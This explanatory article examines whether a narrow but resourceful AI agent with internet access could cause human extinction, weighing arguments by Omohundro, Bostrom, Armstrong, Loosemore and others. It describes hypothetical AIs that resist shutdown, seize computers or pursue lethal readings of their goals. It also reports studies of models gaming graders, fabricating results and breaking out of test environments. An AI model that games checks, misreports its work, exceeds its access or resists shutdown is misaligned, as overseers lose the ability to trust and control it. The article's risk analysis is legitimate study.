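# Could a Simple but Resourceful AI With Internet Access Cause Human Extinction?

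## What is a resourceful but simple AI?

A resourceful but simple AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that lacks the all-round intelligence of an adult human but is good at finding and using whatever is available to it. In the extinction scenario, someone gives such a system a goal and an internet connection. The system reasons in basic ways, splitting a task into steps, checking whether each step worked, and trying something else if it did not. It looks up what it does not know, and for jobs beyond its own abilities it uses software, money, other people's computers, or people themselves. It continues until it does enormous harm, either because the goal is harmful or because the goal gives no weight to human lives. In the worst case no human survives, which is what extinction means here. Much of the disagreement about the scenario concerns the difference between that outcome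 and a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves some alive.

In this scenario, a simple AI is one with less general intelligence than a human adult. General intelligence is the ability to perform well across many different domains, including unfamiliar ones. "Simple" can also describe a short program or a short goal, but a system that is simple in either of those senses can still be very capable. The code that runs a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage) can fit into a few hundred lines, while nearly everything the model can do is stored in billions of learned numbers. Similarly, even a very strong chess program can have a goal as short as "win at chess".

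A resourceful but simple AI can still be better than every human at something. *Minimum Viable Exterminator*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that works out one version of the scenario, compares it to a calculator, which is far better than any person at arithmetic and useless at everything else. Real systems' abilities are also uneven, though less extremely, so no single scale can place a machine below the level of an adult human, and borderline cases will always be arguable.

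Resourcefulness is the ability to reach a goal by finding and using what the surroundings offer, such as information, tools, money, computers and people. This is a working term, and researchers have no agreed measure of it. A measure would be hard to construct because the result depends on the surroundings as well as the system. A program that is useless on a disconnected machine may be quite effective with a browser and a bank card. In people, at least, resourcefulness differs from cleverness. Someone with little schooling can get a house built by asking around, hiring a bricklayer and reading up on the planning rules, while a brilliant person can fail at it. It is harder to say whether the two separate as easily in machines, a question the researcher Stuart Armstrong has tried to model in terms of narrow and general ability.

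### How an AI agent works

AI agents make the scenario concrete. An agent is a model that repeatedly plans, uses tools such as a browser, and reads the results to plan its next step. A language model alone only turns one text into another, so an ordinary program, often called a wrapper, runs this loop and operates the tools. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, points out in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that such a wrapper is not difficult to write in principle. It can turn even a system that has no goals and only answers questions into an autonomous system that uses the answers to work out how to reach a goal. His example is Auto-GPT, a program that did this with ChatGPT.

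Suppose a small workshop tells an agent to find the cheapest supplier of 200 rubber seals of a certain size.

1. The wrapper gives the model a text that contains the goal and a list of the tools available: a search engine, a browser, an email account, a calculator.
2. The model writes a short plan and a first action, which is to search for the part number.
3. The wrapper runs the search and adds the results to the text, so that the model has them in front of it on the next pass.
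4. The model opens the pages of three suppliers and notes two prices. The third supplier shows no price, so the model writes an email to ask for one, and the wrapper sends it.
5. The reply contains the lowest price per seal, but with a minimum order of 1,000. The model corrects its plan: it now compares the cost of the whole order, delivery included, and writes back to ask whether the supplier would sell 200.
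6. The loop ends when the model reports an answer or when it reaches a limit that the workshop has set on time or money.

The model got everything it needed to know about seals from the web pages and the supplier's reply. It only had to choose a sensible next step each time round the loop. With a different goal and different tools, it can follow the same few steps to book a holiday or look for a fault in a piece of software.

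The loop also breaks easily. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete a 40-step job correctly only about 13 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 40). If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, the figure rises to about 82 per cent, even though it is no better at getting a step right on the first try. A good part of what looks like resourcefulness may just be this ability to catch and repair mistakes.

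### How the scenario differs from the superintelligence scenario

The better-known extinction scenario involves a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person. In Scientific American, a scientist who studied extinction risk at the research organisation RAND describes the most extreme form of this scenario, in which an AI is nearly certain to use new technology, such as nanotechnology, to take over the Earth and wipe out humanity. The AI would have to create the knowledge needed to do this, because it does not exist yet. A simple AI can use only knowledge and tools that already exist.

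The essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* considers an intermediate case, in which AIs are "merely human-level" but so numerous that they come to rival human civilisation in population and resources. It compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The danger in this case comes from the number of skilled minds, and a single simple AI lacks both the numbers and the breadth of skill.

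So the two arguments have different weak points. People who worry about superintelligence have to show that someone will build one. If someone does, it is hard to say with confidence what it could not do. People who worry about a simple AI start with a much easier step, because systems of roughly the right kind already exist, but they then have to show that such a system could cause extinction using what the world already offers, without inventions nobody has thought of.

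*Minimum Viable Exterminator* sets three requirements for a system that could kill everyone without having general intelligence. It must be able to design a method, be able to carry it out in the real world, and accept extermination as a permanent goal. The post acknowledges that the first requirement is a weak point. If such a system could find a method without superintelligence, a very small team of human experts should in theory be able to find one too, and the post leaves readers with scientific training to judge whether that is so. It argues that nobody has done it because people have strong inhibitions against destroying their own kind, and very few people who lack those inhibitions have the skill. That may be right, but an equally good explanation is that extermination is not possible with existing means, and the absence of attempts is consistent with both.

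### Five things that must all hold

The third requirement in that list is too strict, because a system can kill people without aiming to. A looser breakdown has five conditions, all of which must hold for extinction to occur.

1. The AI has a goal whose pursuit harms people.
2. It has, or can get, enough knowledge to do harm on a very large scale.
3. It has, or can get, enough means: money, computers, equipment, human help.
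4. There is a route by which the harm reaches everyone, including people on remote islands and people who have taken shelter.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

The overall probability is found by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have held. The figures in this table are invented and illustrate only the method.

| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Running product |
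|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Enough knowledge | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Enough means | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| A route that reaches everyone | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Nobody stops it | 0.3 | 0.0003 |

The result is 3 in 10,000, which illustrates the method and is not an estimate of the risk. A tenfold change in any one row changes the result tenfold. For example, someone who thinks a route to everyone is fairly easy to find (0.5 instead of 0.05) but agrees with every other row would get 3 in 1,000.

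The last row is the probability that nobody stops the system, given that it has already gathered knowledge and means without interruption. People have so far either failed to notice such a system or noticed it and left it alone, so the chance that nobody stops it should be higher than for an AI agent picked at random. Using the figure for a random agent in the last row would make the total too low.

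The table also describes only one system, and there may be a great many. *Minimum Viable Exterminator* accepts that any one system short of general intelligence is very unlikely to succeed, with a chance well below 1 per cent, but argues that many attempts raise the overall chance. Its example is a billion-sided die rolled a hundred million times, which has about a 10 per cent chance of landing on a chosen number at least once. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the rolls are independent. If the 0.05 in the fourth row expresses doubt about whether any way of reaching everyone exists, the answer is the same for every system, and more attempts would not raise that probability.

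Bengio proposes a similar exercise for experts, though for a different machine: an AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. He asks for four probabilities. P_A is the chance that people will know within ten years how to build such an AI at a price that a midsize company can afford. P_B is the chance that someone then deliberately instructs it to do something catastrophic, and P_C the chance that someone instructs it in a way that leaves it autonomous and dangerously at odds with what people want. P_D is the chance that existing defences protect humanity anyway. The risk is then roughly

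P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of the two bad instructions, malicious or accidental, occurs, assuming they are independent. Either one is enough, so counting both raises the total probability, whereas each further requirement lowers it. The five-part chain also has alternatives, though its rows don't list them separately. There are several ways to end up with a harmful goal and several ways to get money. Someone who considers only one way to satisfy each row will get a probability that is too low.

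### Where the idea came from

No one person came up with the scenario. Parts of it appear in discussions of AI risk from the early 2010s, often as asides in arguments about something else. Interviews by Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, are a useful record of that period. According to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), a page that collects the posts, Kruel emailed the same questions to researchers from 2011 to 2013 to find out how academics saw the risks. Respondents included Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Michael Littman, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

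The danger Kruel had in mind came from a machine rewriting itself, not from a simple AI. Kruel asked when a machine would match people or, "perhaps unevenly", outdo them in technical fields such as programming and mathematics, how fast such a machine could improve itself, and how likely human extinction was if someone built a self-modifying AI without proof that it was safe. The phrase "perhaps unevenly" does allow for systems that are strong in some fields and weak in others.

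Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California, listed five conditions that together would make extinction by a human-level AI quite likely, and gave each a rough probability. First, the AI is autonomous and has lasting goals (0.1). Second, it has not been socialised, meaning that it did not grow up among people who respond badly to bad behaviour and so move its goals closer to theirs (0.1). Third, it works out how to use spare computing power on the internet (0.9). Fourth, its goal is very bad for humans (0.5). Fifth, it has no peers of similar ability (0.1). The product is 0.00045, which Demski raised to about 0.001 to allow for routes to extinction he had not described.

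This scenario closely resembles the simple-AI scenario. The most important difference is that the AI in the simple-AI scenario never becomes more intelligent. Demski thought an agent with merely human ability was very unlikely to cause extinction, even if its explicit goal was to destroy humanity. The internet was important in his list because it offered computing power, which would make the AI much more intelligent than a human. In the simple-AI scenario, the internet matters for the knowledge and means it provides.

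Demski also had a doubt about his own method that applies to every calculation of this type, including the table above. He had thought up factors that might reduce the risk and multiplied them together, so the total shrank with each one. He wondered whether he had found so many because he had gone looking for them.

Another of Kruel's respondents, the historian Richard Carrier, distinguished sharply between intelligence and knowledge. He said an internet connection can only add to what a machine knows, and a machine that knows everything a human design team knows is still no smarter than the team. This is a fair reason to doubt that a machine could rapidly surpass its makers, which is how he used it. It is less reassuring about a simple AI, which doesn't need to surpass anyone if existing knowledge is already enough to cause human extinction.

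Carrier also distinguished two kinds of failure. He thought it probable or even inevitable that an AI would have more power than its makers intended and cause deaths before people got it under control. He thought it almost impossible, with a probability below 1 in 10^20, that an AI could prevent people from taking its power away, since it would depend on power grids and servers that people can shut down. This distinction is a good one and corresponds to the last step of the chain, but no evidence about a technology that did not yet exist could justify a probability that low.

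### The claim that a few abilities are enough

By 2023 the idea that an AI could be dangerous without being generally intelligent had moved from forum discussions into the work of established researchers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that AIs "only need a few specific capabilities to cause catastrophe", in reply to the objection that machines that cannot yet drive a car or fold clothes are no cause for worry. For example, a system that could break into computers or create biological weapons would be a serious threat even if it could not iron a shirt. They add that AI has not mastered tasks in order of how easy people find them, so a system that fails at household chores may still be capable at other tasks.

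Bengio makes much the same claim. An AI does not have to be "supremely intelligent or completely general" to become a major threat, he writes, though more intelligence over more domains makes the risk greater. Being good with language but bad at robotics could be enough if the AI can persuade or pay people to act for it. He notes that even a virus could destroy humanity. This example shows that destruction does not require intelligence, but it does not help much with the rest of the scenario, because a virus lacks a resourceful AI's supposed ability to change its approach when one fails.

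Hendrycks and colleagues show in their reply that an AI can lack most human abilities and still be dangerous, but not that any particular short list of abilities is enough to kill everyone. They are writing about catastrophe, which includes extinction but also much less severe outcomes. Later in the same FAQ, however, Bengio writes that specialised AI systems are much safer by nature because they have no broad understanding of how the world, people and society work. He says they can make mistakes, but people are unlikely to lose control of them.

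The two statements are barely compatible. Both can hold if the dangerous system lacks many human abilities but understands the world well enough to navigate it. Such a system would understand more than a protein-folding program and less than an adult. It is unclear how much understanding this takes, and if it takes nearly as much as a person has, the AI in the scenario is not very simple.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an AI also doesn't need a drive for power to do harm. It could cause harm by exploiting a flawed measure of what people wanted, or because its goals shifted over time.

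## Why would a simple goal lead an AI to cause mass harm?

Someone could deliberately give an AI a harmful goal, but an ordinary goal, such as better health or less junk mail, could also lead to mass deaths in two ways. A harmful outcome might satisfy the goal exactly as written, or the AI might cause harm while gathering what it needs to reach a goal that is harmless in itself.

### When a harmful outcome satisfies the goal

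In *An example of deadly nongeneral AI* (2014), Stuart Armstrong imagines a system that designs medicines and has "the goal of reducing human mortality in 50 years". It can access only research on human biology and epidemiology. Its drugs must get past the FDA, the US drug regulator, and its makers have expressed this requirement in terms of physical reactions. The people who take a drug must survive the next few years, and their health must improve somewhat during that time.

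Armstrong, who credits part of the idea to the philosopher Toby Ord, thinks such a system could easily arrive at a drug that does no harm for the first few years and then causes sterility or death. It would probably also look for a way to affect people who never took the drug, because few people can die in the fiftieth year if most are gone after 49.

Suppose, for example, that 60 million people would die in the fiftieth year without a new drug. An excellent medicine might cut that to 40 million, while a drug that kills everyone before then would cut it to zero. Both pass the approval test, because the test ends after a few years. A program that minimizes deaths in the fiftieth year would therefore choose the deadly drug, without any hostility to people.

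The result depends heavily on the definition of mortality. One commenter pointed out that medical statisticians divide deaths by population, and another doubted that anyone would minimise the number of deaths rather than the risk of death for people already alive. If the goal is a low death rate, extinction makes the rate zero divided by zero, and the choice of drug depends on how the program handles that. If the goal is a low risk of death for people now alive, killing everyone gets the worst possible score, but causing sterility still carries no penalty.

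Other commenters expected a system with no model of human minds to reveal its plan when asked, because it could not lie. Armstrong replied that it might print the drug's design and a list of expected improvements by its own criteria, and nobody would realise that "reduced mortality" meant everyone was already dead. Another objection was that mortality is too hard a concept for a narrow system. Armstrong answered that a crude test, such as whether the heart has stopped, would probably be enough for designing drugs.

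That seems right about the goal, but the example assumes a lot of skill. Armstrong calls the system a "super-AI", and it would have to predict a drug's effects years ahead and across a whole population. It also shows no resourcefulness, since people make the drug and hand it out. The example shows that a system can have a deadly goal without general intelligence, but not that a system of modest ability could achieve it.

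*Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, in The Conversation, gives Armstrong's example of a spam filter that is meant to reduce the number of spam messages people receive. If it became intelligent and powerful, it might have all spammers killed, shut down the internet, or have everyone killed. A real spam filter has much the same goal but hurts nobody, because it can only deliver a message or put it in the junk folder. The danger arises when a system whose only goal is to reduce spam can choose from a wide range of actions.

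A developer can give the system more actions to choose from without making it more intelligent, by connecting it to a browser, an email account and a means of payment. The spam example is therefore relevant to a simple AI. But the system would still have to think of killing everyone to stop spam, and prefer that to alternatives such as blocking the senders, which is much easier.

### When the harm comes from gathering means

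Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and time. An agent that seeks these things for that reason is pursuing instrumental goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to pursue such goals unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not value human life. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals would help achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals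 unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources.

Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. He later put the argument for self-protection into a single sentence, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), but it has several premises:

1. The robot chooses its actions by how much good chess they will lead to.
2. It plays no chess while it is off.
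3. Its picture of the world includes this fact, and therefore includes the robot itself, its off switch and the people who might use it.
4. It can find a way to stop people from switching it off, and expects this to gain more chess than it costs.
5. Nothing else in its goals or its design rules this out.

If all five hold, the robot will resist. The same steps lead a robot that is short of computing power to take over other people's computers. This leads to mass harm only if people are also in the robot's way and harming them looks better than working around them.

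A robot can't play chess while it is off, but it needs foresight to know this and find something to do about it. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argues that a system will try to make its goals clear to its future versions if it has "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". Bostrom writes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, so he concentrates on superintelligence. Neither set out to show that a simple AI would behave this way.

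Some instrumental goals need much less foresight than others. A program that runs out of memory halfway through a job has an obvious reason to look for more. Protecting its goals against later changes is harder, because it would have to model itself and what its future versions might do. Self-protection is probably somewhere in between. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the argument, and a language model has probably met it many times in its training text. But a model that can repeat the argument may not apply it unprompted while handling an order for rubber seals.

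Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a stronger objection. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its makers defined, which consists of the game's moves and positions. More computing power will not lead the program to plan outside the board, because nothing outside the board counts as a move. This is a good objection for an ordinary chess program, but it is much less convincing for an AI agent, whose possible moves include sending emails and running commands on a real computer.

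A simple AI with a limited task also has little reason to keep gathering resources, because it has to pay for computers, spend time on them and risk attracting attention. Bostrom notes that even an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources forever to keep checking that it had made 32, provided that doing so had no relevant drawback for the agent. He also says that agents without easy ways to acquire and use resources may often find that it is not worth the effort.

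An AI that depends on people to run power stations and repair servers has an instrumental reason to keep them alive. But recognizing this takes foresight, and a system too limited to plan for its own survival may also be too limited to notice that it depends on the people it is harming.

Training could produce the same behaviour without the AI planning ahead. If a system scored better on thousands of training tasks whenever it took extra time or access, it may keep doing so because training strengthened the habit. Omohundro and Bostrom derive instrumental goals from planning, but for a simple AI, a learned habit seems at least as likely a source, though a less flexible one.

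### Would the AI not see that its plan is absurd?

Richard Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), argues that many of these scenarios are self-contradictory. One of his targets is a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness that decides to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. He asks how a machine could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and still believe that benevolence might mean doing something to people violently against their will. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made a similar objection in 2006 to a scenario in which an AI fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, since it assumes an AI that could control a galaxy but could not distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human one.

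Loosemore traces the contradiction to an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that follows this doctrine cannot consider that its own reasoning may be wrong, even when its programmers tell it so. Yet an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to stop its calculations early. If the programmers object to its plan, it should treat their objection as evidence of an error. He suggests that separate "checking code" in the program could compare the machine's motives with what the programmers say they intended.

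He makes the same charge against Omohundro, arguing that the machines Omohundro describes could pursue efficiency so single-mindedly only if they followed the doctrine. In a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he adds that designers could rank efficiency below other goals.

The usual reply is that an AI can understand what people intend without being motivated to do it. The Conversation's article makes this point about the spam filter. Even if the filter understood that people want less spam and also want to stay alive, it would have no motive to respect the second wish, because it would follow the program it has, not the one it should have had. Similarly, an accountant can know exactly what a tax law is for and still use a loophole in it.

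Loosemore is right that a machine which knows it makes mistakes has reason to recheck its conclusions. But the programmers' protest is evidence of a mistake only if the goal refers to what the programmers want. If the goal is to make a number as high as possible, the machine can agree that they meant something else and still be correct about how to raise the number. So the disagreement is about whether developers can build a goal that refers to people's intentions. Loosemore's checking code is a reasonable proposal for doing that, but it doesn't show that every intelligent machine would have such code.

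Loosemore objects to the idea of a machine that is brilliant at everything except understanding its own goal. This contradiction largely disappears for a simple AI, which is not brilliant at everything. Armstrong's medicine designer registers whether hearts have stopped but has no concept of an intention, so it would find nothing absurd in its plan.

However, a system that does not understand that people who want lower mortality also want to stay alive will probably misunderstand many other things. It may misread a supplier's email or fail to notice that somebody has become suspicious. Such mistakes would matter far more for a system that has to get money and help from strangers than for one that only designs drugs. The scenario therefore works only if the system's misunderstanding is limited to its goal.

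Current language models do not fit that description very well, because working out what people mean is one of the things they do best. If one pursues a goal in a way its users would hate, it more likely understood what they meant but had been rewarded in training for something else.

### The complaint that the examples are contrived

In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2017) wrote that he had never seen an example that made him think "yes, I see how that could happen", and that they all seemed "kind of silly". The examples he collected include a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories and a cancer drug that, much like Armstrong's medicine, works by killing people before they are old enough to get cancer.

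Another example is Turry, a handwriting machine in an essay by the writer Tim Urban. Turry's engineers connect it to the internet for an hour because it is still far below human intelligence, and a month later everyone is dead. The story is about superintelligence rather than a simple AI, because Turry improves its own software and later uses newly built nanotechnology.

Kaufman argues that each example raises the obvious question of why nobody took a simple precaution, such as testing the drug for longer or having the system count the living as well as the dead. He adds that it is easy to give realistic examples of other threats to human survival.

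The best answer is that the examples illustrate a type of failure. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* says the specific scenarios are unlikely but illustrate how an advanced agent with a seemingly innocuous goal could go wrong. A short example also needs a flaw that readers can spot at once, so they can usually think of a fix just as quickly. The flaws that cause trouble in practice are the ones the designers did not see. This answer is fair, but it could excuse any example, however silly, so it needs support from cases in which competent designers left a gap in a goal and a real system exploited it.

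### Reward hacking in current models

There are many cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure of a task without doing what its designers wanted. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking by OpenAI's model o3. Researchers have since measured how often it happens under controlled conditions.

Kunvar Thaman, in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on jobs such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Each job had an honest solution and a shortcut that the model could come across. The models worked in a sealed-off computing environment with no internet access, and their instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman used fixed rules to search the record of each run for exploits, and a manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms.

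In one task, o3 had to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. Instead, it found a file of answers meant for the grading program and copied them in two steps. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small statistical model. It read the program that checked submissions, found that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with made-up results.

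Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model was tested on 40 single jobs and 35 chains of jobs, so a model with a measured rate of zero could still have a true rate of a few per cent. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same basic design and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. The main difference is that R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever scores well. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

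In 72 per cent of the exploits, the model explicitly justified its actions in its written reasoning, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. R1-Zero described its made-up results as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time. A simple misunderstanding does not explain this well, since the model had worked out what the checker would and would not detect.

In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), Yuntao Gui studied what AI models do when there is no answer to copy. Each model attempted 20 hard programming tasks from three large software projects, three times per task. Gui had removed later versions of the code, blocked the network and made the files read-only, but nearly every model still tried to find the answer. The models usually began honestly. When they got stuck, they searched the project's history for a later fix, then its underlying storage, and finally the rest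 of the computer. They rarely did this on the easier tasks and did it more often on the harder ones.

Similarly, Thaman found that models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. Good behaviour on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour on difficult ones, and anything a simple AI tried to do on a very large scale would be difficult.

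Gui calls the behaviour "a learned shortcut" and "not a sign of intelligence", and says models pick it up in training environments that leak the answers. The study did not vary the training, so this is an interpretation. If it is correct, a system can search persistently for ways around a task without much foresight, as the habit explanation of instrumental goals would predict.

Less capable models may not be any safer in this respect. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of the individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as a real user would. All the leading agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but smaller models' scores dropped more on the hidden ones. The drop is an imperfect measure of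 cheating, because a weaker model may simply fail to make the features work together.

All three studies support the claim that designers leave gaps and that AI systems find them, but none supports the claim that the gaps lead to mass harm. The exploits produced false results inside a test, and the successful ones were attractive because they were easy. Copying an answer takes two steps, while killing everyone would take more work than almost any other way to improve a score. Omohundro himself points out that a chess robot whose goal is to raise the number in its record of wins could just change the number. A spam filter with enough access could do the same to its count of messages.

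The gaps are also often easy to close. When Thaman made simple changes to the test environment, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 per cent, and the models were no less successful at the tasks. When the folder containing the answers was gone, o3 did the log search honestly.

Reward hacking is still a concern for two reasons. First, the habit may spread beyond the task where the model learned it. Thaman cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which a model that had learned to hack its rewards also showed deceptive and sabotage-like behaviour in some other tests. Second, a shortcut to a better score can harm people outside the test, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how their test was scored.

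## Is resourcefulness easier to build than general intelligence?

An AI with a harmful goal does little damage if it is bad at pursuing goals, so the scenario also requires competence. It assumes that developers can make an AI good at finding and using what is around it before they can make one that matches an adult in every area. If so, resourceful simple AIs will exist before human-level ones, and more people will probably be able to afford them. But if resourcefulness comes only with general intelligence, any AI resourceful enough to be dangerous is no longer simple, and the scenario becomes the better-known one in which machines match or surpass people.

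### Armstrong's model

Armstrong's *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) questions the idea that the best way to get a machine to do something well is to build a general intelligence and let it specialise. He writes that AI researchers had thought in terms of general intelligence since the 1950s, but that progress came in narrow areas. Computers had won at chess and at the quiz show Jeopardy! without general intelligence, and cars could steer themselves along cluttered roads but do little else. Armstrong thought this record should lower anyone's estimate of how feasible general intelligence is.

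Armstrong later added a small model to show what a world that favours specialists might look like. It has three kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. Each combination of scores takes a certain effort to build and has a certain relative power. He sets power equal to the product of the three scores, because the computer engineer Wei Dai had argued in the comments that a more general intelligence would overpower a being that was very weak in one area. He then supposes that three designs take the same effort to build.

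| Design | Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Even | (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 |
| Two strengths | (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 |
| One strength | (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 |

On these numbers, a developer who wants power should build the specialist.

The formula for power favours generalists because it multiplies the scores. A zero in any area makes the product zero, so a purely narrow system has no power. For the (100, 5, 5) design, one more point of social intelligence adds 25 to its power, while one more point in either weak area adds 500. The specialist is more powerful than the even design only because Armstrong assumes that specialising yields nearly four times as many points for the same work, 110 in total rather than 30. If every point took the same effort and a developer could build only 30, no design would be more powerful than (10, 10, 10).

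Changing the equal-effort assumption can therefore reverse the result. Suppose (30, 30, 30) takes no more work than (100, 5, 5). Its power is 27,000, almost eleven times the specialist's 2,500. A much smaller change is enough, since a generalist overtakes the specialist at 14 on each scale (2,744). So the conclusion depends on whether the same effort produces a generalist with 10 on each scale or one with 14, and nobody has a way to measure that.

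Armstrong gives reasons why the efforts might be equal. High social intelligence may be fairly easy to build but delicate, so adding spatial ability disrupts it. Or systems may improve themselves more easily in narrow domains. He claims only that this "doesn't seem impossible".

The other assumption is that specialists combine badly. If a developer could combine (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) without loss, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. Armstrong supposes that the result would instead be (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than the social specialist has alone. He suspects this because people and computers often work together awkwardly, and institutions made up of many capable people still have blind spots.

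This assumption matters most for a resourceful AI, because resourcefulness largely consists of combining one's own abilities with somebody else's. An AI that is bad at chemistry and hires a chemist is doing in the world what Armstrong says is hard to do inside a single mind. This is a problem for the scenario, because a simple AI will get little out of the specialists it finds unless specialists are easy to combine, and if they are, general intelligence is also easy to build, since developers can make it out of specialists.

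The scenario needs something in between, where using an outside specialist is easier than merging two specialists into one system. This is quite plausible, since people hire plumbers without understanding plumbing, and hiring one requires a much simpler connection than those between parts of a brain. But whoever uses the specialists still has to decide which ones to use and how much to rely on each. One comment on the essay gives the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. Narrow advisers could say how to win over a king, whether the ships are sound and whether the crew is any good, but the planner has to decide how much time to give each of these problems, and they all affect one another. This balancing seems to be a large part of resourcefulness, and it looks a lot like general intelligence.

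Armstrong suggested that the most dangerous AI might have "a bare minimum amount of general intelligence" and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow kind. He remained convinced that general intelligence is possible and deserves the most worry.

### The argument from evolution

Dai replied that people can specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as programming and chemical engineering, and that they did so before evolution produced any creature with a built-in talent for them. He asked why evolution had not already filled these niches with specialised species if specialists were the better design. The obvious explanation is that having a general intelligence learn a specialism is one of the best ways to do specialised work.

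Armstrong did not find the comparison with evolution very informative. He pointed out that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised and that humans may have become intelligent mainly through competition with each other. He also noted that human society reached its present power slowly, by building on past knowledge. He concluded from the human case that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way". Dai answered that, if so, a species will take off technologically soon after crossing some threshold, while it is still a poor general intelligence by any absolute standard.

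That exchange suggests that modest intelligence can achieve a great deal with a large store of knowledge, which would support the simple-AI scenario, but the modest intelligence in question was human. If humans had only the minimum intelligence needed, then that minimum is about human level, and a simple AI is by definition below it. The best counterargument is that people had to discover their knowledge over thousands of years, while an AI can read it. Using knowledge may well take less intelligence than producing it, though the history of a single species isn't enough to tell how much less.

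Evolutionary history also suggests that specialists are easier to produce than generalists but less powerful. Specialised animals appeared first and in enormous numbers, while humans, the only species that can learn chemical engineering, appeared late and now dominate the rest. Rats and crows are probably the closest natural example of resourcefulness without much general intelligence. They live well in cities they could never have built, using food and shelter that people leave around, but they have not gained control of those cities.

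Dai did not think narrow systems were safe. He compared the (100, 5, 5) design to Hitler, in that it would be very good at manipulating people and gaining power but stupid about what to do with it. He concluded that a narrow system with dangerous powers could well take less work to build than a general one, and that even a pure tool becomes dangerous when its user supplies the breadth it lacks. Another commenter observed that this is a worry even if general intelligence is not especially hard to build, as long as there is a reasonable chance that a dangerous narrow system comes first.

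Armstrong had a good reply to the claim that one dangerous skill could be enough: a narrow intelligence can try only one approach, which has to work, while a general intelligence can search through many. A simple AI is supposed to be dangerous because it tries something else when its first attempt fails, which on Armstrong's account is an advantage of general intelligence.

### General reasoners first, or many specialists?

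Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), takes a view close to Dai's argument from evolution and draws a firmer prediction from it. He points out that human brains can do astrophysics even though they evolved to solve other problems, and that the solution happened to work for all the sciences at once. Bensinger accepts that a narrow system could in principle perform heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre, or match a good scientist across all the work of one hard science. But he very strongly expects people to build general reasoners that can do these jobs before they work out how to build narrow systems that can.

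If causing extinction requires original research, Bensinger's view implies that a simple AI is unlikely to do it, because general reasoners would arrive before a simple AI could do that research. His examples are much less relevant to a system that only has to apply what people have already written down. Breaking into a badly protected computer, for instance, requires skill but not original research.

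Some of the more pessimistic writers on AI risk hold a stronger view, that general intelligence has a threshold. They compare it to Turing completeness. A Turing-complete set of rules can compute anything that any computer can, given enough time and memory, while a set that falls just short cannot. Similarly, on this view, a mind either can form concepts for any situation and plan with them, or is stuck with a limited range. People can hear the rules of a new game and work out some tactics before they make a move, while most animals have to learn by trying things and being rewarded. If these writers are right, a system below the threshold could never do anything on a world-changing scale and a system above it would not be simple, so a simple AI could not be resourceful enough to cause human extinction.

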